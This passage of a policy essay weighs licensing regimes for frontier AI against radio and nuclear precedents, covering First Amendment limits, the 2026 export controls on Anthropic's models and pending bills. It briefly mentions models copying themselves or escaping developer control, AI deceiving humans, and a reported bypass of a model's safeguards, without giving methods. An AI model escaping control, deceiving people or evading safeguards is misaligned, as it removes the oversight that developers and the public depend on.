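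The rules for experimental aircraft are especially relevant because a company needs a special certificate even to test one. Reactors similarly need one approval for construction and another for operation. Regulators also require features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest that the equivalents for AI would include keeping a system disconnected from outside networks and stopping it from copying itself elsewhere.

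Nuclear reactors and experimental aircraft are closer analogies to the Hugging Face break-in than drugs or radio are, because they can cause a disaster before anyone sells anything. They are poor analogies for open-weight models, because a regulator of those models would have to worry about huge numbers of downloaded copies, which a reactor's regulator never does.

### Would an AI license be a prior restraint?

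The Supreme Court upheld radio licensing against free-speech objections because there were too few frequencies for everyone. The government could not defend an AI license on that ground, since one company's model does not stop another company from running its own. Judges would have to apply the ordinary First Amendment rules.

Courts would first have to decide whether building or releasing a model is speech, which the Supreme Court has never settled. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. They do not think it protects a model's weights, which are in effect instructions to a machine. They expect courts to protect the text that people produce with a model as the users' own speech.

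Their distinction comes partly from a 1990s case about encryption. Federal rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a license before he could freely share an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A trial court agreed with him that the program was speech. But as Mark and Scher read the later appeal, the judges did not extend free-speech protection to object code, the version of a program meant for a computer rather than a person. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so another court could take a different view.

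If the First Amendment does apply, Mark and Scher would classify a license to release a model as an administrative prior restraint, the same legal category as a parade permit. Courts can accept such a system only if the agency has clear standards, decides promptly, justifies any refusal and allows appeals to a court. The FRC would have failed at least two of these requirements, because it relied on a vague public-interest standard and made stations prove that they met it.

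The duty to justify a refusal would also complicate approval regulation, which normally requires the developer to show that its model is safe. If the tests were inconclusive, a drug-style agency would refuse approval. Under the free-speech rule, it might have to allow the release unless it could show that the model was dangerous. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, warns more generally that computer scientists may propose rules that are illegal, while lawyers propose rules that are technically impossible.

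Mark and Scher see a way around this for content-neutral rules, which do not depend on what anyone says. Courts do not require the same procedural safeguards for such rules, and the government has to show only that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. A requirement to protect a model's weights from theft, or to isolate the model during tests, would probably qualify.

A rule that a model must not explain how to make a biological weapon does depend on content. The government would need a compelling interest and a rule that restricted little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, and the government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher are less sure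 that the government could justify a rule by the danger that people will lose control of AI, because some judges may find that danger too abstract.

Thierer and Chilson write that drug-style approval "sounds an awful lot like an unconstitutional prior restraint". That objection is overstated for rules about theft and isolation, but it would be serious for a license that depended on a model's political answers. The two kinds of rules can be hard to separate. Mark and Scher acknowledge that safety training can make a model's political biases worse, so even a test about weapons could indirectly change what the model writes about politics. A standard as vague as the "public interest" would make this problem worse and give a court more reason to strike the law down.

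## Is the United States already licensing frontier AI, and what would a law change?

No federal law requires a license to release an AI model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get an export license before letting any foreigner use two of its most advanced models, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request. Critics call this de facto licensing because it works like a license requirement, although no law imposes one. One bill in Congress would let the government temporarily suspend a dangerous model, and another would require approval before release.

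### From voluntary review to shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the White House blocked the company from widening access to it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the block "informal, highly improvised, but a licensing regime nonetheless", according to MindStudio's *Dean Ball on Claude Mythos*. Some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recounts, but President Trump chose a milder approach.

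He signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide how strong a model's hacking abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer such a model for government review for up to 30 days before they plan to share it with other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The order states that nothing in the section that sets up this process authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

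Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an individual export license before the company shared Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a related public model, with any foreign national anywhere in the world (HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check each one's nationality. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

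The government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models on the market carried the same risk (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). It also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

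On June 26, with the controls still in force, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

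The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether companies could share their models with foreign governments.

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) makes the fullest case that the United States is already licensing frontier AI. He argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, the export controls on Anthropic turned the government's requests into threats, so the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

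Conner accepts that the controls may have been legitimate, but he is more worried about what officials could do under secret rules. For example, they could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. He does not claim that either has happened.

Free-market critics have used similar language. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* describes an "ad hoc licensing regime".

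The administration's executive order describes the review as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. The June 12 controls did not literally contradict that disclaimer, which covers only what its own section of the order authorizes and does not stop the Commerce Department from using export law. Conner nonetheless calls them a stark contradiction. The department also lifted the controls in less than three weeks, which fits a response to a specific security problem better than a plan to license every model. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Trump was still denouncing a "globalist scheme to control" AI in September.

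But Lawfare reports that the administration had no plans to put the same controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. This selectivity is hard to explain if the danger came from the models' abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

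The June 12 letter was literally licensing, at least for foreign users, because Anthropic needed a license and did not have one. The GPT-5.6 episode is better described as de facto licensing, because OpenAI could presumably have gone ahead legally. It is harder to say whether that label still fits under the August framework, because its terms are secret.

### How much is it like Hoover's system?

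Although Hoover's legal authority was weak, most radio stations followed his rules because they benefited from the rules and wanted good channels. AI developers also have reasons to stay on good terms with officials. OpenAI, for example, has a contract to provide AI on the Defense Department's classified systems.

The legal basis for the June controls was also open to question. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that traditional export controls assume that something moves from one country to another. Frontier models usually stay on American servers, and customers use them over the internet. Export law does treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model.

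Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 about "emerging and foundational technologies". The section covers technologies that officials have identified through a process that includes public comment, so a court might also have asked whether they had identified these models that way.

Even so, Lutnick had much more legal power than Hoover, and a company that defied the Commerce Department in 2026 would have risked far more than Zenith did in 1926. A willful violation of the export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, whereas Hoover could not get a $500 fine imposed on Zenith for ignoring its assigned wavelength. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court.

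Zenith got its ruling by openly breaking the terms of its license. Anthropic obeyed the June order. OpenAI complied with a request, so in its case there was no order for a judge to review.

Hoover was far more open about radio than the government has been about frontier AI. He made his plans at conferences, and his department printed the wavelength assignments, so a station owner could see what every rival had received. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not make the June 12 letter public. The August framework was also unpublished. A developer therefore has trouble finding out whether its competitors face the same demands.

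In June, the sudden changes also cut off allied governments that used Mythos for cybersecurity. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile" and argues that it undercuts AI safety efforts around the world.

### Two bills and three state laws

Anthropic and some opponents of licensing want Congress to replace these arrangements with a law. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, which opposes approval before release, also calls for clear statutory standards, but its author suspects that Anthropic will use the episode to push for the kind of licensing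 the newsletter has warned against.

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees that day, and it had gone no further by September.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 23. It is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

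Some states have already passed frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at about the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

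| | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release? | No | Yes, for advanced AI | No |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents and register; the largest developers must also hire licensed auditors | Submit plans before development; never build superintelligence | Publish a safety framework and report incidents; in Illinois, annual audits from 2028 |
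| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day for most violations, and up to 10 years in prison for willfully breaking an emergency order | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases | In New York, up to $1 million for a first violation |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar a large developer from building or running a frontier model unless it filed a disclosure statement every year and paid a fee. This registration requirement resembles a license, but it gives officials no grounds for refusing a developer that files properly. The 1912 radio law was similar in this respect, as the appeals court read it in *Intercity*. The Sanders-Casar bill would allow officials to refuse a developer.

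The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, including safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could still sue developers under the federal rules.

### How precise are the tests?

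The FRONTIER Act defines its subject much more tightly than the Radio Act did. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon in ways that are not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

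The bill is less precise about how much risk is too much. Auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose, using invented figures, a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. At 10 percent, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails. Two competent auditors could easily disagree by that much, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate such probabilities. The bill also doesn't specify whether a developer's own profits count as benefits.

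This vagueness matters less than it did in radio, because the auditors could only recommend changes. A developer would face penalties for refusing to hire an auditor, withholding records or misleading officials, but the bill sets no separate penalty for rejecting the auditor's advice. Officials could stop a model only if the danger was imminent.

Under Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, developers could go to prison if their AI meets the definition of superintelligence. That definition includes AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks. Today's best models already match people at many tasks, so officials could argue about whether the ban covers them.

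Casar also wants to ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive humans. Almost any chatbot can deceive somebody, so unless the bill defines these signs narrowly, the new department would have at least as much discretion as the Federal Radio Commission had.

### Who would decide, and who could fire them?

Both current bills would rely on a cabinet department, the arrangement that supporters of a radio commission opposed in 1927. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would issue emergency orders, and an under secretary whom the Secretary appoints would write the rules and license the auditors. The Sanders and Casar bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence with a scientific advisory board. The president could dismiss the head of either department for any reason, including a refusal to punish a company the president disliked.

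The obvious alternative is a commission with members from both parties, but Congress may no longer be able to protect them from dismissal by the president. In 1935 the Supreme Court let Congress forbid the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without good cause. In 2020 the court ruled that Congress could not protect the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in the same way. In 2025 it let Trump keep dismissed members of two federal employment boards out of office while their lawsuits continued, although the law allowed their removal only for cause.

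A commission can be vulnerable even without these rulings, as the FCC is. Congress never barred the president from removing commissioners without cause in the Communications Act, and the judge in the ABC case thought the FCC's chairman was following the president's lead. A seat on a commission still has some advantages over a cabinet post, since members of the other party can dissent in public, but they can't do much more if the president's party has the majority.

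### Staff, money and private auditors

Like the Radio Act, Trump's executive order came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that agencies must carry out the order with existing funds, and that it is unclear what resources they will have for testing models.

The FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules. Developers' fees would pay for the registration system, but the bill appropriates no money for anything else. Private auditors licensed by the government would do most of the technical work.

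To get a license, an auditing organization would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it would test a developer's safeguards. It would then have access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and would send a report to the developer and the under secretary at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

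This would spare the government from hiring hundreds of specialists at AI industry salaries or borrowing them from other agencies as the radio commission did.

But only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need these auditors. Few companies are that large, so an auditor would depend on a handful of clients, who could choose a more lenient firm next time. To discourage leniency, the bill would revoke an auditor's license if a model it approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the auditor had identified the problem. Losing the license would have to be the main deterrent, because the bill bars nearly all lawsuits against auditors over a catastrophe.

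### Could a developer challenge an order?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if there was no time. The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have the burden of justifying the order, whereas at radio renewal hearings the burden was on the broadcaster.

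This provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders.

Under the bill, judges could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or illegal, but before a final order they could hear only constitutional claims. The Secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days, let the provisional order expire, and never have to defend the evidence in court. Those 45 days are two and a half times as long as the controls on Anthropic lasted. The Secretary could not issue the same provisional order again unless the facts had materially changed.

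The bill responds most directly to the events of June with a clause that makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other restriction based on such a risk.

The clause has a large gap, however, because it covers only restrictions that officials impose wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could instead cite a lesser threat to national security and use export law as before, so they would face fewer obstacles when the danger was smaller. The weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic called narrow, might well have counted as a lesser threat.

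An informal request like the one to OpenAI would be even harder to control. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model's release, which might include a request. But a company that complies to keep the government's goodwill is unlikely to sue.

### Room for newcomers

The FRONTIER Act would create few obstacles for a new developer. A developer that spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years would only have to publish a report on each frontier model, report serious incidents and obey emergency orders. Officials could raise the spending, revenue and computing thresholds but not lower them.

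The thresholds could also exempt dangerous companies. A developer counts as large only if it has more than $50 million in revenue, so a company that spent $20 billion on research but sold almost nothing would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are, though it is a reasonable guide to whether the company can afford an audit.

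The Sanders-Casar bill would probably favor established companies, at least for a while. It would pause the most advanced development until the new department had written its rules, but Casar said it would not pause all AI systems. Leading developers might therefore be able to keep selling their current models during the pause, while a newcomer that needed a more advanced model to compete would have to wait. Hoover's freeze on new stations had a similar effect.

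### Limits on control of what models say

Unlike the Radio Act, the FRONTIER Act does not ban censorship, but its narrow definition of risk would protect developers better than the Radio Act's ban protected broadcasters. The Secretary could not suspend a model for insulting the president or giving one-sided answers about an election, because neither could plausibly lead to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one of the listed ways. The definition also excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form.

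The 2026 arrangements offer no such assurance. The executive order concerns hacking abilities, but a secret framework could contain other conditions, and a developer might accept them to get quick approval. Conner fears that officials could demand control over a model's answers in exchange for allowing its release, and notes that Trump has already signed an order against what Trump calls "woke AI". There is no public evidence that officials have made such a demand, but if they made one privately and the developer agreed, the public might never find out.
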